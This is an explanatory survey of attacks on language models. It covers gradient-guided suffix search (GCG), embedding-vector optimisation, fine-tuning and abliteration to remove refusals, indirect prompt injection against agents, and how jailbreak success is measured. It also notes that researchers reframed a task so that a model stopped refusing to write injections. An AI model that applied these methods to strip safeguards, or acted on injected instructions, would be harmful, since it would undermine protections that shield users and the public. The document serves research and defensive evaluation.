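# White-box, embedding-space and fine-tuning attacks on language models, and which is the likely threat

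## What an attacker can reach and what an attacker can change

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text and produces a likely continuation. With suitable training, the continuation reads as an answer to a question. Some developers keep their models closed, running them on their own computers and selling access through a service. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. Most developers of both kinds use refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons.

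An attacker who wants an answer the model refuses to give can write a prompt by hand. With a copy of the model, the attacker can also calculate a prompt that works, feed the model numbers in place of words, or retrain it until it stops refusing. These attacks differ in the access they need and in what they change, and much of the confusion about which one to worry about comes from labels that don't distinguish between the two.

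### From a request to an answer

When someone types a question into a chatbot, software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector (a long row of numbers) that represents the token inside the model. The embeddings go through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes the results, called activations, to the next. The last layer produces a score for every token on the list. The software picks a token with a high score, adds it to the text and repeats the process to get the next token.

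A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed while the model answers questions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual training sequence. Pre-training on enormous amounts of text gives a model broad abilities, including some its developer doesn't want it to have. Further training on model answers and human ratings then curbs the unwanted outputs. Refusal training is part of this later stage, and attackers can target it to recover the earlier abilities. It adjusts the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, so there is no separate refusal component to protect. A provider may also put filters around a closed model, but someone who downloads an open-weight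 model can run it without any.

An input-space attack changes only the text given to the model. An embedding-space attack optimises the input vectors directly without changing the weights, and a latent-space attack alters the activations in the inner layers while the model runs. A fine-tuning attack trains the weights further to weaken the safeguards or restore an ability that the developer removed. An attacker can also edit the weights directly, for instance to suppress the internal signal behind refusals (refusal-direction removal, or "abliteration").

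Text is harder to optimise than vectors. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so nobody can try them all. There is also no token halfway between two others, whereas a vector can be changed by any amount. An attacker who holds the weights can compute a gradient, which shows how a small change in the inputs or weights would change the output, and then move the vector slightly in a direction that helps the attack. The embedding attack in *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) relies on being able to make these small changes.

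### Who can change what

The NIST taxonomy separates an attacker's knowledge from the attacker's capability. Knowledge ranges from "white-box" (full) through "grey-box" to "black-box" (little or none). Capability includes "query access", the power to send inputs, and "model control", the power to alter the model's parameters through open weights or a public fine-tuning service. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) proposes dropping the "box" terms and stating, for each component of a system, whether the attacker can read it or write to it. The table below does roughly that for a language model.

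| Access | Change the text | Change embeddings or activations | Change the weights by training | Change the weights by direct edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Yes, by trial and error | No | No | No |
| Text plus a fine-tuning service | Yes, by trial and error | No | Yes, but the provider runs the training | No |
| Public weights | Yes, with gradients as a guide | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen weights | Yes, with gradients as a guide | Yes | Yes | Yes |

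The fine-tuning service differs from the other rows because its customer can change the weights without being able to read them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists it separately from white-box access because the attacker uploads data and watches the outputs but never sees a parameter. The provider can inspect the data and reject it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) includes restricted fine-tuning interfaces and safety tests after each update among the defences, but neither helps against someone training a downloaded copy.

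An attacker can make the same changes to public weights as to stolen ones. The two differ in how many people have them and how hard they were to get. In both cases the attacker changes a private copy, which leaves the provider's own service unchanged.

The "text only" category isn't exact either, because some services return the probabilities of candidate tokens or let customers adjust them, which gives an attacker searching for a prompt more information than the answer alone. An attack may also need more access to prepare than to carry out. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) separates the planning of an attack from its execution and classifies the attack by whichever needs more access. An attacker needs a model's weights to find a prompt using gradients but only a text box to send it, so a prompt found on an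 open-weight model may work against a closed one.

Verma and colleagues also suppose that attackers who reach the internals or the training process are most likely insiders or states. That is a sensible guess for a closed model, but it is wrong about access to the weights of an open-weight model, which an attacker can simply download.

### Two meanings of "white-box"

White-box access to a language model is the ability to read its weights and compute gradients through it. The term "white-box attack" is less settled, and two large surveys of the field define it differently. Both are called *SoK*, short for "systematisation of knowledge", a survey format in computer security.

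Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), who sorted 272 papers in *SoK*, use "white-box" broadly. They include malicious fine-tuning, local edits to weights or activations, disabling safety components and planting hidden triggers, as well as using gradients to search for prompts. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, use the term narrowly, for an attacker who has full access to the parameters and gradients but uses that access to find better prompts. They explicitly assume that the attacker cannot fine-tune the model, because they want to study failures that arise from the model's own behaviour.

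Which attack is the likely threat depends largely on whether "white-box" is used in its broad or narrow meaning. Under the broad meaning, downloading a model and training away its refusals is a white-box attack, so white-box attacks and fine-tuning are not competing answers. Under the narrow meaning they are separate, and gradient-guided prompt search could turn out to be rare while fine-tuning is common. Two people who agree on the facts could therefore disagree about whether white-box attacks are the main danger or an academic exercise, because they use the term differently. Fine-tuning through a provider's service is not white-box under either meaning, since the customer never reads the weights.

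Two other classifications divide attacks differently from both of these. Che and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker changes. They count gradient-guided prompt search as an input-space attack, even though it needs the weights, and changes to embeddings, activations or weights as tampering attacks. The NIST definition of white-box knowledge includes the training data. Read strictly, it would make most attackers who download an open-weight model grey-box, because developers seldom publish all their training data.

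The ambiguity arose as researchers began to assume more capable attackers, a shift traced in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Earlier research concentrated on image classifiers. In the standard problem, the attacker could shift each pixel by a small amount, say 8 steps on a scale of 255, and had to make the classifier name the wrong object. The strongest attackers could read the weights but not change them. Allowing them to change the weights would have made the problem trivial, since anyone who can retrain a classifier can train it to be wrong.

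Researchers dropped both limits when they began attacking language models. They stopped bounding the input because any text might draw out a harmful answer. Schwinn and colleagues likewise put no limit on how far their embedding vectors may move. The attacker now also wants information from the model and need not preserve its other abilities while getting it. Retraining the model can therefore serve the attacker, so fine-tuning and pruning (deleting some of the weights) now count as attacks.

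Rando and colleagues think this has made progress harder to track, because without a bound it is difficult to compare defences or even to say what counts as an attack. For example, a person who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage gets harmful output but learns nothing new. They also report a more hopeful view, that preventing one kind of behaviour in every context may be conceptually simpler than classifying every image correctly. This is more reassuring for a model whose weights are fixed than for one the attacker can retrain.

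### What the attacker wants

The simplest goal is to misuse one's own copy of a model. Schwinn and colleagues observe that a person can run an open-weight model on consumer hardware, without going through a provider, and use it to spread dangerous information or influence an election. Everything in the "public weights" row is available to this attacker. Since no one can monitor the requests or cut off access, the choice of method depends on the effort required and the quality of the resulting model.

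Another goal is to recover knowledge that the developer tried to remove. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold knowledge it still has, while unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. An attacker who suspects that the knowledge is still there can try repeatedly to extract it, and needs to succeed only once. Schwinn and colleagues therefore count a question as answered if the correct answer appears at least once in many attempts.

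Researchers pursue the same goal for their own reasons. Schwinn's group proposes embedding attacks as an "interrogation" tool for checking whether unlearning worked. Che and colleagues compare their tampering attacks to testing a building under loads several times greater than it will carry. A published attack may therefore be intended as a test of the model rather than a prediction of what criminals will do.

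The remaining goal is to attack a system that someone else runs, such as a closed chatbot or an assistant with access to another person's files. Vassilev and colleagues list what the attacker may want: forbidden output, private data, corrupted behaviour, or a service that stops working. Changing one's own copy of a model does nothing to that system. An open model's weights help only in planning the attack, which must then be sent as text and get through any filters the operator uses, unless the operator also offers fine-tuning. Verma's group gives the example of a provider that fears bad press from a hostile journalist. That provider should worry most about prompts written by hand.

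### What makes a threat likely

An attack that works in a laboratory may never be used in practice. Apruzzese and colleagues propose estimating an attack's likelihood by comparing the attacker's benefit with the cost, then combining likelihood with damage to get the risk, and only then asking whether a defence is worth its cost. They reviewed 88 papers from leading security conferences and found that 27% did not mention cost. Many of the others left out human time and expertise. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no telltale mark, rather than computing an adversarial input.

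Four tests follow from this way of thinking.

- **Access:** who already has what the attack needs, and how hard is it for others to get?
- **Cost:** how much computing, money, skill and labour does it take?
- **Effect:** does the attacker end up with useful answers from a model that still works well?
- **Observed use:** is there a record of people doing it outside a laboratory?

The expertise and resources an attack requires are easy to misjudge. *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) applies the cost-driven approach to language models but leaves out gradient-based prompt search, on the grounds that it demands strong expertise and significant resources. That may be right about the resources, but public code reduces the expertise needed. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, all six of the prompt searches that need full white-box access have public code. Changing weights has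 also become less demanding. *TamperBench* (2026), a framework for testing how well safeguards survive such changes, points to abliteration and to LoRA, a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

A lack of observed attacks is weaker evidence for downloaded models than for services that keep logs, because a person who alters a downloaded model leaves no trace with any provider unless they publish the result. Apruzzese's group found little evidence of adversarial examples in the wild, but their cases were spam, phishing and malware detectors in 2022. They also acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, though nobody can yet prove it.

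### Measuring the effect

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which an attack gets a response that a judge counts as a success. The judge may be a person, another model or a crude list of phrases. If the attacker may try each request up to K times, one success usually suffices, which quickly inflates the rate even though the attack is no better. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that succeeds 1% of the time with one attempt and about 60% of the time with 90.

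How success is judged matters even more. Nguyen's group ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models with the same 50 requests. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a model graded how useful the answers were. The researchers read one model's answers and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. For the best-known gradient-guided prompt search, run against Llama 2, the success rate was 34%, 4% or 18%, depending on which of three judges was used.

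A success rate thus depends on the whole experiment. Hong and colleagues describe each result as a combination of model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons are between results that aren't comparable. Readers can therefore learn very little about which attack is stronger by comparing percentages from different papers.

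StrongREJECT is an attempt at a better judge. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, assembled 313 forbidden requests in six categories and an automatic grader. The grader decides whether the model refused (1 for yes, 0 for no) and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5 and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

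A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer that is vague and implausible. An answer with ratings of 4 and 3 scores 0.625. The researchers checked the grader against human ratings of 1,361 responses. Its scores differed from the human ones by about 0.08 on average, with almost no bias in either direction. A search for refusal phrases was off by 0.58 on average and scored responses 0.48 too high overall. One reason they found for the gap is that prompts that get past refusal training often make the model less capable, so it complies but answers badly.

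StrongREJECT uses only questions that a person with internet access could answer within an hour, so that the requests are safe to publish. A high score therefore shows that a model will help, but not whether it knows anything dangerous. WMDP-Bio tests for that knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that could be used for harm, and researchers use it mainly to test unlearning. In experiments by Che and colleagues, a standard Llama 3 model answered 70% correctly, and eight unlearning methods reduced that to between 24% and 32%. If an attack raises the score again, the model still had the knowledge after unlearning. The score is only a proxy, however, because a model that picks the right answers may not be able to do laboratory work.

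Harm scores also need a check on general ability, because a model can score low on harm simply because it no longer works well. Two of the eight unlearned models had low WMDP-Bio scores partly because they could barely write fluent text. On a test of long answers they scored 0.12 and 0.13, against 0.78 for the original. An attack can also damage general ability, leaving the attacker with a model that refuses nothing but is of little use. *TamperBench* therefore reports both StrongREJECT and MMLU-Pro, a test of general ability, after each attack.

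## Searching for prompts with the weights in hand

The best-known way to search for a prompt with gradients is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Before GCG, people mostly wrote attack prompts by hand, and automatic searches rarely worked on models with refusal training. GCG leaves the attacker's request unchanged and adds a short string of tokens, called a suffix, after it. The suffix usually looks like gibberish to a human reader.

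### How the search works

GCG scores each candidate suffix by how likely it makes the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. The assumption is that a model that has started to comply will usually continue. GCG scores the opening rather than one particular harmful answer because most questions have many possible answers, and the attacker doesn't know them in advance. The target includes the restatement because a search for "Sure" alone could find a suffix that meant "never mind, tell me a joke", and the model would agree to the wrong request.

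If x is the whole input and y₁ to y_H are the tokens of the desired opening, the quantity to reduce, called the loss, is

L(x) = −log p(y₁, …, y_H | x).

The loss is 4.6 when the opening has a 1% chance of appearing and 0.7 when it has a 50% chance.

The attacker lowers the loss by swapping tokens in the suffix. With 20 positions and tens of thousands of possible tokens, there are hundreds of thousands of single swaps, and testing any of them exactly requires running the model. The gradient estimates each swap's effect quickly but roughly, because replacing a token is not a small change. So the attacker uses the gradient only to make a shortlist, runs the model on a random batch of swaps from that list, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

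This search is slow. One 20-token suffix takes about 256,000 trial runs of the model, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Another problem is that the search picks tokens but the attacker has to send text, which the target's software may split into different tokens. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) had to reject every swap that did not survive conversion to text and back.

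### Success rates, then and later

Zou's group first tested GCG on two small open-weight models, searching for a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful requests. The attack worked for 99% of the requests on Vicuna-7B, a model trained on ChatGPT's answers, and for 56% on the chat version of Meta's Llama 2. The group then searched for a single suffix that would work on many requests, using the summed loss over 25 of them. On 100 new requests, that suffix worked 98% of the time against Vicuna and 84% against Llama 2. AutoPrompt, the older method that GCG extends, worked 35% of the time against Llama 2. The main difference is that AutoPrompt chooses in advance which position to change, while GCG compares swaps at every position.

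These numbers date from 2023, and lenient scoring probably inflated them. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which adopted the scoring method of Zou's group, only searched the answers for stock refusal phrases.

Later measurements are much lower. *SALSA* (2026) reports 21% for GCG on Vicuna-7B, 22% on a larger Llama 2 and 43% on Mistral-7B. Vicuna is unlikely to have become that much safer, so most of the gap presumably comes from different requests, judges and amounts of computing. *SALSA* also proposes a rival attack, and researchers with a new method have little reason to tune the old one for its best results. The safest reading is that GCG often works on small open-weight models, but its measured success rate varies widely between studies.

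### Who would need it

GCG seems an unlikely threat because nobody outside a laboratory appears to have a reason to use it. Someone who holds the weights and wants a forbidden answer has easier ways to get it. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, found that optimising the input vectors was orders of magnitude faster than searching for text. Changing the weights can also stop the refusals permanently instead of one prompt at a time. Someone who doesn't hold the weights can't compute the gradients that GCG needs.

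The argument works for people who attack their own copy of a model, but it is weaker for people who want to attack a system someone else runs, since weights can still help them plan.

### Prompts carried over to a closed model

Zou's group took suffixes found on Vicuna and Guanaco, another small open model, and tried them on closed models with 388 test requests. The table gives the percentage of requests each closed model answered.

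| Closed model | Request alone | With one suffix | With any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The last column counts a request as answered if at least one of the suffixes worked, and for PaLM-2 the researchers also allowed eight attempts with each suffix. The result still surprised people because the attacker had no access to the closed models' weights. Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes transferred so well to the GPT models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's output. They also found that transfer improved during the first half of the search, then fell as the suffix became too closely fitted to the open models.

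The paper includes evidence against the attack's practical value. A researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all the reworded requests succeeded. Replacing "generate instructions" with "create a tutorial" was often enough.

Later work has mostly found that attacks transfer poorly to newer models. *TAO-Attack* (2026), an improved gradient search, produced a suffix on Vicuna that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo 82% of the time but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. Hofer's group ran a stricter test on agents, which are models that can operate tools such as email or a bank account. They hid an attacker's instructions in material the agent would read, a method called indirect prompt injection. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, for example by sending an email.

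The researchers optimised their injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and kept only cases that worked on it at least once. The injections succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, where injections designed to work across many tasks succeeded 7.7% of the time.

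The relationship between the two models thus seems to matter a great deal. A developer that sells a closed model and publishes a close relative of it may give attackers a better starting point than an unrelated open model would. The direction of transfer matters too. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes from a Llama 3.2 model worked better on a less firmly trained Qwen model than Qwen suffixes did on the Llama model. Transfer is therefore harder for an attacker who starts from a weakly defended open model and targets a well-defended closed one.

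Transfer can still work, though. *SALSA* trains a generator on suffixes from three model families, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and reports that its suffixes remain effective on GPT-4o. Using several families seems to help the generator learn patterns that don't depend on any one model's refusal training. But GPT-4o is now an old target, and all the closed models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier.

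An attacker can also skip the open model and search against the closed one directly. Hofer's group did this with TAP ("tree of attacks with pruning"), in which one language model writes candidate prompts, another grades the target's responses, and the search drops weak candidates and refines strong ones. TAP needs only the target's responses. Against GPT-5, it succeeded in 4.7% of trials and, over repeated attempts, at least once on 30% of the task pairs. Those rates are modest, but GCG's transferred injections succeeded in under 1% of trials on the same model.

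### A public model behind a text box

This threat is harder to dismiss when a company builds a product on a public model and runs it unchanged. The attacker can download an exact copy and compute its true gradients, so the attack doesn't have to transfer from a different model. The attacker still has to enter the attack as text, which is what GCG produces.

Hofer's group tested a similar case. They gave the attacker the weights of Qwen3-4B and full knowledge of the agent's design, but let the attacker plant text only where an outsider could, such as in an email or a shared file. They combined 20 ordinary user tasks with 16 malicious ones into 80 pairs, and ran each attack four times from different starting points.

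| Attack on Qwen3-4B | Success rate | Time per search |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, for one known task | 23.0% | 1.5 hours |
| TAP, for one known task | 44.6% | 0.6 hours |
| GCG, for many tasks at once | 24.1% | 21.9 hours |
| TAP, for many tasks at once | 45.2% | 2.4 hours |

TAP, which does not use the weights, succeeded almost twice as often and took less time. The researchers then replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random swaps and changed nothing else. On the two groups of tasks they tried, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. The gradient seems to predict the effect of a swap so poorly that choosing swaps at random works as well.

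An exact copy of the model is still valuable. The random version also has to run the model to calculate each candidate's loss, which is easy to do with a local copy and often impossible through a text box. An attacker can also run TAP on a local copy and practise for as long as necessary without the company seeing any failed attempts. In this case, the main benefit of having the weights may be private practice, and the gradients may add little.

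One advantage of GCG is that it needs no help from another model. TAP relied on GPT-5 to write the injections. When the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote them instead, the success rate of injections for many tasks fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, well below GCG's. Models with refusal training may also decline to write attacks. GPT-5-mini's refusals left 37% of the injections empty before the researchers reframed the job as a security assessment. An attacker with a graphics processor but no capable, cooperative model might therefore prefer GCG. Such attackers are probably rare, and open-weight models that help write attacks would make them rarer.

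The company's choices also affect the attack. *Snare* (2026), which proposes a defence against optimised suffixes, reports that suffixes found on a base model stopped working entirely on versions adapted with LoRA. Ordinary customisation might not stop them all, but the result suggests that an attacker can't rely on an old copy once the company has trained the model further. A filter may also help. In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), Turbal, Metevier and colleagues write that existing defences easily detect GCG's incoherent suffixes. Their own attack produces readable text and doesn't need direct access to gradients.

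### Other searches and human testers

*The Attacker Moves Second* offers a broader comparison, but not a clean one, because Nasr's group chose the attacks they expected to work best against each defence. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The attacks used gradient search, reinforcement learning (in which a language model learns from trial and error to write better attacks), a search in which a language model repeatedly revises earlier attempts, and human testers. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

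They ran the gradient attack, GCG, on only one of the 12 defences, a protective text added to the prompt. GCG got past it 96% of the time, against 98% for reinforcement learning. So GCG can still work very well, and the paper contains no evidence that it would have failed on the other 11. But the researchers call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on text directly. They explain this partly by comparison with image classifiers, where simple gradient algorithms broke defences far better than any person could. Researchers expected the same of language models, but got attacks that are slow, need a lot of tuning and routinely lose to skilled people.

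The paper compares human attackers with its automated revision search, but not with gradient-based attacks. The humans were taking part in a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the comparison covers 29 scenarios that both they and the search had attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios within 800 queries, while the participants succeeded in all of them. This comparison favors the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them broke it, while the search got a single run. Of the three people who attempted every scenario, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A fairer conclusion is that the search performs about as well as a strong individual and a crowd does better than either.

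Nasr and colleagues also report that, with no defence in place, the search typically found its first working injection against Gemini 2.5 Pro after 13 queries. Zou's group set a different task, so this isn't directly comparable with GCG's 256,000 trial runs, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the search needs far fewer attempts than GCG.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues looked in three places for evidence of what attackers actually do, rather than what they could do. One was a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, which they searched in August 2022. The term "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" produced six.

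They then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about half of these before they had 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The tricks were crude, and phishers have used some of them for decades. They included blurred, cropped or stretched logos, altered company names, and pages with no logo at all.

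Apruzzese and colleagues' remaining evidence came from a 2021 contest to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors, which they cite in support of their point about human time and expertise. The winning team of two planned to build replicas of the detectors but dropped the idea because it would have taken too many queries. They won after 42 days by using their detailed knowledge of how web pages work. One person with similar expertise got a perfect score in 12 days but came third because they used more queries.

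The phishing evidence has a gap because the researchers looked only at pages that had left the detector uncertain. An adversarial page good enough to pass as harmless would not have been among them.

A more basic objection is that these attackers couldn't compute gradients, because the detectors were closed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for systems that detect network intrusions, also on the grounds that a real attacker has no white-box access to a deployed detector. Open-weight language models remove that obstacle, but the argument about effort still applies and is if anything stronger, because downloading the weights makes the easier attacks possible too.

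Security researchers also reply that defenders should prepare for the strongest attacker, not the typical one. Nasr's group deliberately assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and argue that a defence that fails after a day on rented processors isn't secure. That is a good rule for testing whether a defence works, but it doesn't help judge which attack is likely, and a company with a limited budget needs to know both.

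It may not matter much whether attackers compute gradients or guess. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker who runs a search like GCG but picks the changes at random. For language models, the random swaps that Hofer and colleagues tried did at least as well as swaps chosen with the gradient. A company that runs a public model should therefore test it against automated prompt search, whether or not the search uses gradients.

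## Optimising the input vectors directly

Someone who runs a model on their own computer can skip the embedding lookup and pass any vectors they like to the first layer, instead of giving the model text. Schwinn and colleagues proposed this as an attack on open-weight models in 2023 and tested it more fully the following year.

### The objective

The attack has the same aim as GCG, which is to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to help. The attacker keeps the embeddings of the request, e, adds a few free vectors, v, after them, and adjusts only v to reduce the loss

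L(v) = −log p(y | e, v),

where y is the desired opening. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker lowers the loss by moving v in many small steps. Since v may move any distance in total, the final vectors usually don't correspond to any word.

An individual attack finds separate vectors for each request. A universal attack finds one set that works for many requests, by minimising the average loss over N of them:

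L(v) = (1/N) Σ −log p(yᵢ | eᵢ, v).

The universal version is more useful to an attacker, who can compute the vectors once and attach them to new requests. Schwinn and colleagues optimised universal vectors on half of a set of harmful requests and tested them on the other half. The attack succeeded 91.6% of the time on Llama 2 and more than 96% of the time on versions of Mistral and Llama 3 with circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers. Individual attacks succeeded on every request for every model tested, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and took about a second each on the smaller models.

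### Why vectors are easier to search than text

The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and each token's embedding consists of 4,096 numbers. A 20-token suffix has 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible values. An attacker who optimises 20 input vectors directly can freely adjust 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers.

The vectors are easier to optimise than strings because the attacker can change them gradually, even though there are far more ways to set the numbers than there are strings. One gradient calculation gives the direction in which to move all 81,920 numbers, and this estimate is accurate as long as the step is small. GCG swaps whole tokens, and those steps are too large for the estimate to be reliable.

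Optimising vectors directly also allows stronger attacks than text does. Every string of 20 tokens is also a set of 20 vectors, so the best vectors work at least as well as the best string, and almost certainly better. Choosing one token from 32,000 gives about 15 bits of information, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits. Partly for this reason, Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, use embedding attacks as an upper bound on what a text-only attacker could do. They vary the attack's strength by letting it control anything from 1/32 of each vector to all of it.

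The bound is informative mainly when a defence works. A model that resists a thorough embedding attack would probably also resist prompts of the same length, but one that fails might still be safe from prompts, because there may be no text with the same effect as the vectors.

Optimising the input vectors directly is much faster than GCG. In the 2023 experiment by Schwinn and colleagues, the attack made Llama 2 produce the desired opening for every test request after an average of 8.8 passes through the model, whereas GCG has a budget of about 256,000 trial runs for one suffix. A pass that computes gradients takes more computation than a plain run, and GCG can succeed before it uses up its budget, but neither factor is nearly large enough to explain the gap.

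Even when the model produced the opening, the researchers found that it sometimes began repeating the same phrase after a few sentences.

### Faster than fine-tuning?

Schwinn and colleagues (2024) concluded that the universal attack required less computation than fine-tuning and was more successful. The figures differ between the preprint and the final version, which appeared at NeurIPS.

| Comparison on Llama 2 | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
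|---|---|---|
| Share of requests used to optimise the attack | 25% | 50% |
| Method of scoring | Search for refusal phrases | Judge model |
| Fine-tuning for 50 iterations | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Iterations the attack needed to match it | 30 | 9 |
| Higher rate reported for the attack | 93.6% after 90 iterations | 91.6% after 20 iterations |

The fine-tuning result is the same in both versions, even though the researchers changed the test requests and the scoring. That could be a coincidence, or they may have carried the number over from the earlier experiment. If they did, the final version compares results measured in different ways.

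The claim about memory is ambiguous too. In both versions, "25%" appears in brackets after the statement that the attack needs significantly less memory, and it could mean a quarter of the memory or a quarter less. The comparison also counts iterations, but one iteration of fine-tuning isn't the same amount of work as one iteration of the attack. The fine-tuning baseline was a single short run on 100 examples using a low-memory form of LoRA, which is reasonable, but an attacker could train for longer or try other data.

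A clearer advantage of the embedding attack is that it needs only requests and the openings of compliant replies, while fine-tuning of this kind needs examples of harmful conversations. This advantage matters less if suitable training data is easy to find.

### How many of the answers are harmful

The preprint measures success by searching outputs for refusal phrases, so nonsense that contains none counts as a success. Schwinn's group acknowledged that the search can also miss real successes, because it counts a harmful answer with a disclaimer as a refusal.

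Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, measured how much this matters by rerunning the attack on four small open-weight models with 520 requests. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, 82.7% of the answers contained no refusal phrase, but two language models acting as judges agreed that an answer was harmful in only 18.1% of cases. For the group's own attack on Qwen3, the phrase search instead underestimated the success rate, giving 38.7% where the judges gave 72.7%.

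According to the judges, Schwinn's attack succeeded on 46% of requests for Vicuna, 49% for Llama 2 and 18% for each of the two newer models. It did better than GCG on every model except Llama 3.2. These rates are far below the 100% that Schwinn's group reported for individual attacks, and one likely reason is that Schwinn's group allowed more attempts per request. They checked the output at 20 points during the optimisation and counted a request as answered if any output was harmful, while Li's group scored one final answer. In the preprint, the success rate on Llama 2 was 68.5% when Schwinn's group counted only the first output with the desired opening, and 100% when they counted all of them.

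An attacker using their own computer can make 20 attempts and keep the best, so the higher figure has some meaning. But they have to recognise the good answer, which is difficult if they asked because they didn't know it.

Li's group also propose a stronger attack that adjusts the embeddings of the request itself instead of adding vectors after it. Schwinn's group had avoided this because it might damage text quality. Li's attack succeeded on 72% to 79% of requests, according to the judges, and most of the answers stayed on topic. So the weaker results for the original method don't show that embedding attacks are weak in general.

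Neither group checked whether the answers were correct. Schwinn and colleagues found that the attacked models' text had lower perplexity, meaning it was more predictable to a language model. They took this as a sign of quality, but repetitive text is also predictable.

### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Schwinn's group also used the attack to look for knowledge that unlearning had failed to remove. They mainly tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 questions with short answers, such as the name of Harry's godfather. The original Llama 2 answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned version 3.6%. Under attack, the unlearned version answered up to 30.9% correctly, so it seems to have kept nearly all the knowledge.

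The attack optimised only for an opening that agreed to answer and never included the answer itself, so any correct answer had to come from the model. The first two percentages are based on one answer per question, while the third counts a question as answered if the right answer appeared in any of many outputs, so the third isn't directly comparable with the first two. Some of those outputs came from decoding the activations of inner layers into text, and without them the best rate was 25.5%.

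Repeated sampling recovered much of the knowledge without any attack. When the researchers sampled 100 answers to each question, the unlearned model got 27.8% of the questions right at least once. Sampling and the attack together reached 38.2%, more than the original model got in one try. Average success per attempt is a fairer comparison, and Schwinn and colleagues report 3.6% for sampling and 9.7% for attacks that produced the desired opening. The attack therefore made each attempt nearly three times as likely to succeed, a real effect but smaller than the jump from 3.6% to 30.9% suggests.

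Lower loss didn't always mean better answers. The attack recovered more with one or five free vectors than with 20, and universal vectors worked better than individual ones. The researchers concluded that an attack with too much freedom fits the opening of the answer so closely that the rest suffers.

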